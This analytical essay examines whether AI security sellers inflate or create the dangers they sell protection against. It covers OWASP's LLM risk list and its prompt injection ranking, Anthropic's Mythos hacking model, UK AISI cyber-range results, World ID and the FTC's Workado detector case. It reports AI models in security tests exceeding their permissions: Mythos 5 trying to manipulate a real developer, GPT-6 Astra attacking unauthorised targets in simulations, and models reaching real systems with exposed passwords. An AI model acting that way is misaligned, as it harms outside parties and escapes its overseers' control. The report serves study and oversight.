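A sponsor gains more from being associated with the list than from trying to rig it. In March, OWASP (2026) reported that larger companies had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera, and took this as evidence of the "foundational role" its frameworks had played "in shaping the AI security market". OWASP had an obvious reason to make this claim, since the same announcement welcomed eight new sponsors, but it is still striking that the publisher of a neutral list of dangers is proud of having shaped a market.

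Sellers also tend to read the list as support for their own products. The head of Securiti, a data security company, said the 2025 edition showed that firms must protect every step through which data passes. An executive at FusionAuth, which makes login and access software, told ReversingLabs that the 2026 edition's advice comes down to identity and authorisation. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), a post on the blog of the internet company Akamai, includes Akamai's Firewall for AI among its key takeaways. Any of them may be right, because the list is broad enough to support all three readings.

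Readers can't easily tell how many of the people behind the list work for such companies. Under OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), all participants should declare conflicts, but only directors, principal officers, employees and members of committees with powers delegated by the board have a formal duty to disclose them, and they disclose to the board, not the public. The published work must name contributors and reviewers under the project's governance rules, but it doesn't have to give their employers or financial ties. So a volunteer who works for a filter company could probably help vote prompt injection into first place without readers finding out.

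The medical panels did better on disclosure. Fourteen of the 15 in the 2013 study published a disclosure section, and without those sections no one could have calculated the 75% figure. To get the equivalent figure for OWASP, a researcher would have to look up the contributors one by one.

Applying the Institute of Medicine's rules in full would be hard. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, sits on the project's board and is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a cybersecurity company, as OWASP (2026) openly states in its September announcement. A ban on people like Wilson would remove much of the expertise, because many of the people who study these attacks work for companies that sell defences. An easier reform would be to ask voters who employs them and publish separate rankings for those who work for sellers and for everyone else. If both groups ranked prompt injection first, the voters'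 ties to sellers would matter much less.

### When the vote and the incidents disagreed

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked the vote against records of actual incidents. According to ReversingLabs, itself a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to identify the 6,639 records with enough detail to use. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders argued that one noisy year of data should not override the collective judgement of practitioners.

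| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | How the vote compared with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Broad agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

It isn't obvious how prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, with prompt injection first in the vote and eleventh on incidents, the best place outside the top ten. Its score would be

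0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post from another security vendor, reports that the two measures fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that risk was second on both, combining plain ranks would give it a score of 2 and put it first. OWASP therefore presumably combined something else, such as the size of each risk's vote, and prompt injection must have had a large lead.

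Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count, which is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The explanation is sound in principle, because good defenses can keep incidents rare even when the threat is serious.

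Incident counts can mislead in other ways too. A prompt injection attack may be recorded by its result instead of its method. If a planted instruction makes an assistant leak a customer's file, the database may list the incident as a disclosure of sensitive information. Companies have little reason to publicise attacks they suffered, and attacks that nobody noticed can't appear. Counts also don't measure severity or how many systems were exposed. The classifiers set aside 1,075 records that lacked detail, about 14% of the total. If vague reports are more common for some risks than for others, excluding them would by itself skew the ranking.

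The defence effect can explain away any low number. If many incidents are evidence that a risk is serious, and few incidents are evidence that people are fighting it hard, no count could ever move prompt injection down the list. Drug companies argued similarly that a condition looked rare because doctors were missing it, which was sometimes true. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. This complicates the explanation, but both statements can be true if the successful defences lie outside the model, for example in limits on what it may do. Checking this would mean comparing systems with and without such limits, which OWASP's count doesn't separate.

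Misinformation, where an AI system gives a wrong answer that people or other software act on, had the widest gap. A sceptic could point out that the voters overrated a risk for which many companies sell filters and underrated one that involves no attacker. But security specialists spend their days thinking about attackers and may see a confidently wrong answer as someone else's responsibility, which would explain the gap just as well without a commercial motive. Breaking the vote down by employer would help to tell the two explanations apart.

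The case for excessive agency is stronger, because the vote and the incidents both support it. Its rise also makes sense because many companies moved between the two editions from chatbots that answer questions to agents that can delete files and send messages, so an AI system with too many permissions could do more damage. OWASP had expanded the entry in the 2025 edition, which may have added some cases, but a wider definition wouldn't by itself make agents more common.

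OWASP's advice about excessive agency is to give AI systems fewer tools and narrower permissions, which a company can often do with the software it already has. For the list as a whole, it similarly advises companies to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that fooling the model does little harm. OWASP is therefore recommending cheap alternatives, whereas in the five-part pattern they go unmentioned. But Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it could leave organisations less secure.

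### Applying a medical checklist to an AI risk

In 2017, Jenny Doust, a researcher on the 2013 panel study, and colleagues published a checklist in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for changing the definition of a disease. The last three of its eight items cover the benefits of the change, its harms and the balance between them, all of which the panels had left out.

OWASP widens definitions too. Invicti describes at least four of the ten entries in the 2026 edition as broader than before, and none as narrower. Prompt injection now explicitly includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video. The clearest change is to system prompt leakage, which OWASP renamed "hidden context exposure" and extended to everything in the model's context that the user can't see, such as tool descriptions and internal policy documents.

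| Checklist item | Hidden context exposure |
|---|---|
| What changes in the definition? | It grows from the developer's hidden instructions to all hidden material |
| How many more cases will there be? | No estimate; probably many, since most AI agents have hidden tool descriptions |
| What prompted the change? | Developers now put much more than instructions in front of the model |
| Does the new definition predict harm? | Plausibly, because leaked details help an attacker, but there is no figure for how often an attack follows |
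| Would different people classify cases the same way? | Doubtful; a leaked password also counts as sensitive information disclosure |
| What are the benefits? | Developers stop hiding passwords and other secrets in places that users can reach |
| What are the harms? | Time and money spent on leaks that give an attacker nothing useful |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Unmeasured; it depends on the remedy |

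The entry resembles a "pre-disease". OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks easier, much as raised blood pressure makes a stroke more likely. Its severity scale starts at "informational", where a leak may do no damage. A tool that flagged every such leak would be accurate but would waste a lot of people's time.

The wider definition is defensible because of the remedy OWASP attaches to it. Developers should assume that users can discover anything in the hidden context, and should keep secrets out of it. This costs little and works whether leaks are common or rare, so by the net-harm test the wider definition is unlikely to do much damage. A company that instead buys software to stop every leak is relying on a number that nobody has supplied, the fourth item in the checklist.

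## Do AI developers sell protection against dangers they create?

At least two do. Anthropic and OpenAI build models that can break into computer networks, and both sell security tools that run on their models. BetterUp, by contrast, did not make the chatbots behind workslop.

In the best-documented case, which concerns hacking, a government tester with nothing to sell found a danger roughly as serious as the developers had described. This largely answers the charge that developers exaggerate the danger to sell protection, but not the complaint that they helped to create it.

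### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

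Instead of releasing Mythos, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text about as long as a word). The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since it valued them at the prices it charges. They resemble the free samples that drug companies give to doctors, which can help patients and also get the doctor used to the brand.

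Anthropic's stated reason was that defenders needed a head start, because other developers would soon have similar models and some might not deploy them safely. It also said it had not yet built safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It openly said it wanted to sell models of this kind widely once it had those safeguards.

Anthropic widened access within weeks. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also mentioned a new product, Claude Security, which at that point used the company's public models to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs.

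The US government then intervened. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists a notice that Mythos 5, the next version, was unavailable, and a later notice that the company had restored it to some American organisations after export controls ended. A personal blog, *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), dates the withdrawal to June and the return to July.

By August, customers could use the withheld model through a commercial product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Claude Security now offered Mythos 5 and that partners' security tools soon would too. It also announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. In October, Anthropic let security teams apply for one of three levels of access, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Mythos 5.2 followed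 on 9 November with a 20% price cut, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic offered it to American public-sector security teams that pass a check, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than the April prices. The public can buy the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Only vetted customers can get the model without some of these restrictions.

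### The bomb shelter

Later in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his remarks on the Core Memory podcast. Altman said it was "clearly incredible marketing" to tell people "We have built a bomb" and then "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", with the shelter available only to customers the company had picked. He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it. But he conceded that "some of it's real" and that there would be "legitimate safety concerns".

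The $100 million that Altman presented as a price was the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. The comparison better fits what came later, when customers paid by the token or bought Claude Security.

Altman also runs a competitor, OpenAI, which was already selling a similar product or about to. In October 2025, six months before Mythos, OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an AI agent that searches a company's code for flaws and proposes fixes. In March 2026 it began offering the agent to paying customers as Codex Security. By November, Anthropic's comparison of the two companies' models included an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber.

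OpenAI later restricted its own models too. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its label for the most dangerous level of cyber ability, and then released the model without its most advanced hacking abilities. "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use," the blogger wrote. Either OpenAI had reasons other than marketing for holding models back, or it had seen that doing so was effective marketing.

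Developers have at least one good technical reason not to rely on refusals alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks aimed at hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try again. The figure doesn't measure OpenAI's whole defence, which also includes monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

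A commentary in Fortune (2026) doubts that fear is good marketing. It argues that airlines learned that a company does itself more damage by voicing a fear about its own product than by keeping quiet. But a bank that fears hackers can't leave the internet the way a frightened passenger can stay at home, and it will probably spend more on security. The export controls are better evidence for the commentary's view, because a company that persuades a government its product is dangerous may lose permission to sell it.

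Some parts of the five-part pattern are present. Anthropic produced the figures, and the launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. Anthropic also did some condition branding in June, when it called the dangerous models it expected from its rivals "Mythos-class", naming the hazard after its own product. None of this shows whether the claim about Mythos was true.

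### What a tester with nothing to sell found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and sells neither models nor protection. It depends on developers to give it early access and let it switch off their safety filters, and it describes itself as "a trusted testing partner". This dependence could make AISI reluctant to embarrass a developer, but it gives the institute little reason to flatter Anthropic in particular.

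AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. A year earlier, no model could solve any. AISI also built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model could complete an attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next-best model.

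The table adds results from two later AISI reports, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
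| Cooling Tower (includes industrial equipment) | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no weakness planted on purpose) | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April results support Anthropic's claims, but not on every point. The test networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Anthropic's boldest claim was about finding unknown flaws in real software, which is a different skill from taking over a test network. The main evidence for that claim is the flaws themselves, such as the one in OpenBSD, though how many of the thousands mattered is a separate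 question.

The December results on Zero Energy partly filled the gap. AISI built the range over five months with help from a security firm, SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, and there were still no active defenders. Even so, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Two competing developers had each described its own model as alarming, and AISI, an outside tester, broadly agreed with both.

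In April, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems properly and keep logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for protection against common attacks. Organisations can do most of this without buying an AI model.

### Would the danger exist without the seller?

If Anthropic had not built Mythos Preview, another developer would very probably have built a similarly capable model within months. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and completed The Last Ones as often as Mythos's first version had. Ten attempts each is too few for a precise comparison, but it is enough to show that Anthropic was not the only developer with a model this capable. In June, after AISI had published that result, Anthropic was still predicting that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, though one company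 had already come close.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that Mythos's hacking ability came from the same general improvements that every leading developer is pursuing, so Anthropic did not have to train it specially for hacking. The article's author discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the security firm Corridor, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Anyone can download, modify and privately run open-weight models, so no developer can withdraw one or watch what people do with it.

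AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. If open-weight models followed Mythos Preview at the same distance, they would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether they would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around that by asking again. A full run on a cyber range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and about $85 with the Claude models it was compared with.

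In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers give people unauthorised access to commercial models, so the big developers' products probably contribute to the attacks, but the open models would remain available if those products were withdrawn.

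The flaws were already there, too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said the risk came from "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", not from new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). A programmer left a hole in OpenBSD 27 years ago, for example, and AI developers have only made it easier to find.

The weakness of this defence is that every developer can use it. If five companies are within a few months of one another, removing any one of them would barely delay the danger, but removing all five would delay it a great deal. Anthropic can truthfully say that the hazard would exist without Anthropic, but not that it would exist if there were no similar companies either.

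The best argument for the company is that it gave defenders a head start. From April until attackers got something as good, defenders could use Mythos while most attackers could not. On this argument, someone has to build a dangerous model first, and it may as well be a developer that gives it to defenders. Platformer calls this Anthropic's "founding thesis in action", but also a "deeply uncomfortable premise", since it makes building the dangerous model the only way to be protected from it. How much the head start helped depends on how many flaws people repaired before it ended.

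Programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that securing a system now requires spending more tokens looking for its flaws than attackers will. AISI's data give this some support, because Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per run. Such a contest would be very profitable for a company that sells tokens. But the argument overlooks that defenders can share their work, since once someone fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the fix is protected. Anthropic's large price cuts are weak evidence against the idea that it is overcharging frightened customers, because the cuts could also be explained by its having far more customers than in April and a competitor with similar models.

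### World and proof of being human

Altman's comparison could also apply to Altman himself. In 2019, he co-founded World, then called Worldcoin, which lets people prove online that they are human. A person looks into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the pattern into a code, so that nobody can sign up twice. They then get a World ID, which can show a website that they are a unique human without giving their name. OpenAI makes some of the best-known tools for producing humanlike text, images and speech.

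The problem is real, because AI has made it cheap to run thousands of convincing fake accounts or to imitate a particular person. But it would exist without OpenAI, for the same reason that the hacking danger would exist without Anthropic. Fake accounts were a nuisance long before ChatGPT, and many other companies' models can now write plausible messages. World and OpenAI are separate companies, and there is no evidence that OpenAI makes its models better at imitation to help World.

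But the stated purpose of the project has shifted. In 2021 its founders presented it mainly as a way to give a new cryptocurrency to everyone on Earth, with an iris scan to stop people from claiming twice. By its public launch in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's, telling humans from AI had become one of its main selling points. Drug companies changed their explanation of female sexual dysfunction when they had a new drug to sell, whereas this product stayed much the same while the reason for having it became stronger. The founders may have been opportunistic, or they may just have built something that became more useful.

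World does not charge people for an ID, and in many countries it has given them cryptocurrency for signing up. Its backers profit from the currency, about a quarter of which the project set aside for its investors, its developers and the company that runs the project. Users hand over a scan of their eyes, which they can't change if something goes wrong. Kenya suspended the project in 2023 over concerns about security and privacy, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans there.

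A website can check a government ID instead of a World ID, or limit what new accounts may do, and a family worried about cloned voices can agree on a password. A government ID reveals more about its holder, so World ID may be the more private choice for some purposes. But a World ID shows only that a human signed up. Someone else may be using the account, since people can lend or sell theirs, and a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's text.

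If Anthropic sells protection against a danger it creates, so does Altman, through OpenAI and World. Anthropic comes out better for keeping its most dangerous model from the public while it sold protection, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone. It comes out worse for making both the hazard and the remedy within one company and collecting the money for each. Anthropic's claim was easier to check, because AISI could give Mythos a network to attack and count the takeovers. Checking World's claim that the internet needs proof of personhood would require finding out how many accounts are run by machines and how much harm they do, and the accounts that matter most are those nobody has spotted.

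### Creating a hazard and exaggerating one

Disease mongering is usually closer to exaggerating a condition than to creating one. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, did not cause restless legs syndrome. A company that creates a hazard can describe it accurately and still leave its customers worse off, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a break-in would cost a firm $5 million, and the firm has a 2% chance of one each year. A seller says the chance is 4% and offers to halve the risk for $60,000 a year. The seller may be exaggerating, or the 4% figure may be true because the seller has released something that doubled the risk.

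| | Exaggerated hazard | Created hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of a break-in before the seller acted | 2% | 2% |
| Real chance afterwards, without protection | 2% | 4% |
| Expected loss that the protection prevents | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Price of the protection | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Result of buying it | $10,000 lost | $40,000 saved |
| Firm's position compared with before the seller acted | $10,000 worse | $60,000 worse |

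In the second column, the firm should buy the protection, which easily passes the net-harm test. Yet the firm ends up six times worse off than the firm that believed an exaggeration. The test doesn't capture this loss because it compares having the protection with not having it, with the danger present in both cases.

Exaggerated dangers and dangers that developers create also need different solutions. A buyer can guard against exaggeration by checking independent figures, such as AISI's. Those figures don't protect against a hazard the developer created, and they strengthen the case against the developer, because the more dangerous testers find its model, the more harm it may be responsible for. Dealing with created hazards requires rules about what developers may release, or a way to make them pay for the damage.

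In the example, one seller is responsible for the whole increase in risk. Applying that to Anthropic would be unfair, because Anthropic never put Mythos on general sale and rivals would have raised the risk within months anyway. Anthropic's share of the increase is the risk it added by speeding up the AI race, or would add if someone stole the model.

Some companies have seen a market in iatrogenic harm, which is harm caused by medical treatment. Court filings that became public in 2019 show that Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had considered a move into treating opioid addiction under the name Project Tango, though the plan did not go ahead. Opioid addiction is a real condition, and the treatment might have been good, but people were shocked that Purdue would make money from both opioids and treatment for addiction to them.

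Tests meant to make AI systems safer have led to attacks on outsiders, which is close to iatrogenic injury, or harm caused by medical treatment. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the first of these incidents were stunts to show off powerful products.

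That suspicion became harder to believe when AISI had an incident of its own. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts in late July and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer. AISI had switched off the AI developers' filters and given the models internet access, so an ordinary customer would be less likely to see such behaviour.

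The institute then studied the question in a simulation, where no model could reach a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, again with its filters off, attacked targets without permission more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Customers who use such a model to find vulnerabilities in their own systems therefore have a reason to monitor what it does to other people's systems.

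## Do the AI remedies work, and who checks them?

Some AI remedies work well, but vendors usually don't have to prove it before selling them. A drug company must convince a regulator, with results from trials on patients, that a new prescription drug does what the company claims, while a company can start selling a detector for AI-written text or a filter for prompt injection without any such review. In the United States, the main official check comes after the product is on sale, if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, decides to bring a case.

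### What a drug trial shows that a benchmark doesn't

In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to either the drug or a comparison group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. They decide in advance what will count as improvement and record side effects in both groups. The comparison group matters most. In the American trial of ropinirole for restless legs, 73% of patients on the drug responded, but so did 57% of those on the placebo. Without the placebo group, GlaxoSmithKline could truthfully have told people that nearly three-quarters of patients got better.

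A vendor's benchmark usually gives only the equivalent of the 73%. The vendor runs the tool on items whose true status it already knows, such as essays by students and essays by chatbots, and counts how many the tool labels correctly. That count is useful, but the test items may not resemble what customers will submit. The score also doesn't measure what customers do with the results, or whether they end up better off than with a free alternative.

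Even a good academic benchmark can leave out much of what a buyer needs to know. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But every program in CyberGym contains a known flaw, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would report a flaw in a program that has none.

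A group of large companies could run a proper trial of a filter by giving it to half their departments, chosen at random. After a year, they could compare the two halves on successful attacks, hours lost to false alarms and legitimate work blocked by the filter. The trial would need many departments, because successful attacks are probably rare in any one of them.

Being AI does not exempt a product from trials. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which an AI medical device needs randomised trials and regulatory studies at its launch. American regulators clear many devices because they resemble one already on sale, so the framework is more a goal than a description of current practice. Still, a company has to deal with a regulator before it can say its software diagnoses cancer, but not before it says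 its software diagnoses cheating.

### Where drug approval falls short

A drug often has to beat only a placebo, not the best existing treatment. Trials may last a few months even though patients will take the drug for years; the ropinirole trial lasted 12 weeks. Companies usually run the trials themselves, and the published account can be misleading, as it was for SmithKline Beecham's trial of paroxetine in adolescents.

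Regulators also sometimes accept a laboratory measure in place of an improvement that patients would notice. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. Some harms appear only after sales begin. The FDA approved alosetron for irritable bowel syndrome in February 2000, and its maker withdrew it that November after reports of severe bowel complications and deaths.

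A regulator approves a drug for a diagnosis but does not control how many people get the diagnosis, and this is the gap that matters most for disease mongering. Paroxetine passed its trials in people with social anxiety disorder, but that did not stop anyone from persuading people with much milder symptoms that they had the disorder too. Drug companies ran all of their best-known awareness campaigns under a system that required proof of efficacy, so a similar rule for AI tools would not by itself prevent the same thing, though it would at least establish that a tool helps some people.

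### The Workado case

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of making a false or unsupported claim that its AI Content Detector was 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, about the same as a coin toss.

The trouble seems to have come from the kind of text used to train and test the model. According to the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), the model behind the detector had learned from abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had neither built nor trained the model, and had never tested whether it was as accurate on marketing copy and other plain writing, which customers mostly submitted. Yet in October 2023 its website had said that the detector learned from blogs, Wikipedia and essays. A drug company that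 tested a pill on one group of patients and sold it to another would be making a similar mistake, but the regulator would probably notice before the pill was sold.

FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the agency's formal analysis, describes the 53% as the share of non-academic, AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. On that description, the detector missed 47% of AI text, and its result was far below 98%. The figure leaves out how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing, so it doesn't show whether the detector did better than a coin toss, which would flag half of all human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be disappointing but much better than a coin toss.

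Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. After a public comment period, the FTC voted 3-0 to make the order final. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the agency on its compliance. It must also post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. The order does not fine Workado for the original claim.

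Posting the evidence would be a sensible rule for every seller, but the order binds only this one. Other companies have to guess what the FTC would accept. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing and would likely require information about how a company had trained and tested its model. The case was also slow, with the complaint coming about 18 months after the October 2023 website claim. That was long enough for the chatbots the detector was supposed to catch to have changed several times.

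### How often detectors accuse the wrong person

Some AI detectors work much better than others. In a 2025 working paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three leading commercial detectors and one open-source detector on texts of several kinds and lengths. The best commercial detector had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero, and the open-source one did much worse. A buyer in 2025 could therefore get an excellent detector or a nearly useless one, and could not have used the advertisements to tell them apart.

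Results from 2023 were far worse. Stanford researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors labelled 61% of them AI-written. The same tools were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. OpenAI released a free detector that January and reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

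All of these results go out of date quickly, since a detector that could recognise the chatbots of 2025 has to be tested again on those of late 2026. A drug that worked in its trials will normally keep working, except against germs that evolve resistance to it. The problem is harder for prompt injection filters because attackers can design attacks to get past them. Independent researchers have generally found that these filters stop many familiar attacks but miss a good share of those designed to evade them.

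### Why an inflated figure makes a tool look better

A buyer who knows a tool's error rates still cannot tell how far to trust a flag without knowing how common the problem is. Suppose a tool catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If *p* is the share of items that are true cases, the share of flags that are right is

0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 items.

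| True cases among the items | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,600 | 300 | 92% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The tool is the same in every row. When true cases are rare, its 5% error rate applies to very many innocent items, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

An exaggerated estimate of how common a problem is therefore makes the problem seem worth paying to solve and the product seem more trustworthy, even if the seller says nothing false about the tool. Someone who believed the headline that 40% of AI-generated content is workslop, which misreported a survey of workers, would expect 92% of the flags from a workslop detector with these error rates to be correct. If the true share were 1%, about 85% of its flags would be wrong, and a manager who trusted the 92% figure might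 reprimand the wrongly flagged people without checking further.

Benchmarks can create the same impression by accident. If a vendor tests its tool on equal numbers of human and AI texts, 95% of the flags will be right because half the texts are AI-written. A single "accuracy" figure can also mislead when AI texts are rare. If they make up 1% of the total, a tool that never flags anything is 99% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy Workado advertised.

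A buyer can check a seller's prevalence figure fairly easily once the tool is running. With these error rates, the tool would flag 39% of all documents if the true share were 40%, and about 6% if it were 1%. A firm that bought the tool expecting a 40% share but finds it flagging 6% of documents has reason to doubt either the seller's figure or the tool.

A tool that raises false alarms can still be useful. If 1% of items are true cases, a person who checks only the flagged items reads 585 instead of 10,000 and still finds 90 of the 100 true cases. That may be worthwhile if a check takes a minute and a missed case costs thousands, but it isn't if each flag starts a disciplinary hearing.

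### Are most software flaws harmless?

A correct flag can still be overdiagnosis if the thing flagged was harmless. Software flaws are the best place to look for overdiagnosis in AI, because AI tools now find them in enormous numbers and other people track which ones attackers use.

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 security flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The count comes from VulnCheck, a security company, which attributes most of the newly found flaws to AI-assisted searching. Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), but that figure alone doesn't show that the other 98.6% are overdiagnosed.

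That goes too far, even as arithmetic, because if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, 700 of 50,000 flaws would be exploited, and 1,400 of 100,000.

The share fell between the two years, so the number of exploited flaws did not quite double. VulnCheck added 884 entries to its catalogue of exploited flaws in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). The figure for the first half of 2026 comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

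| Period | Flaws recorded | Flaws newly listed as exploited | Exploited as a share of recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% |
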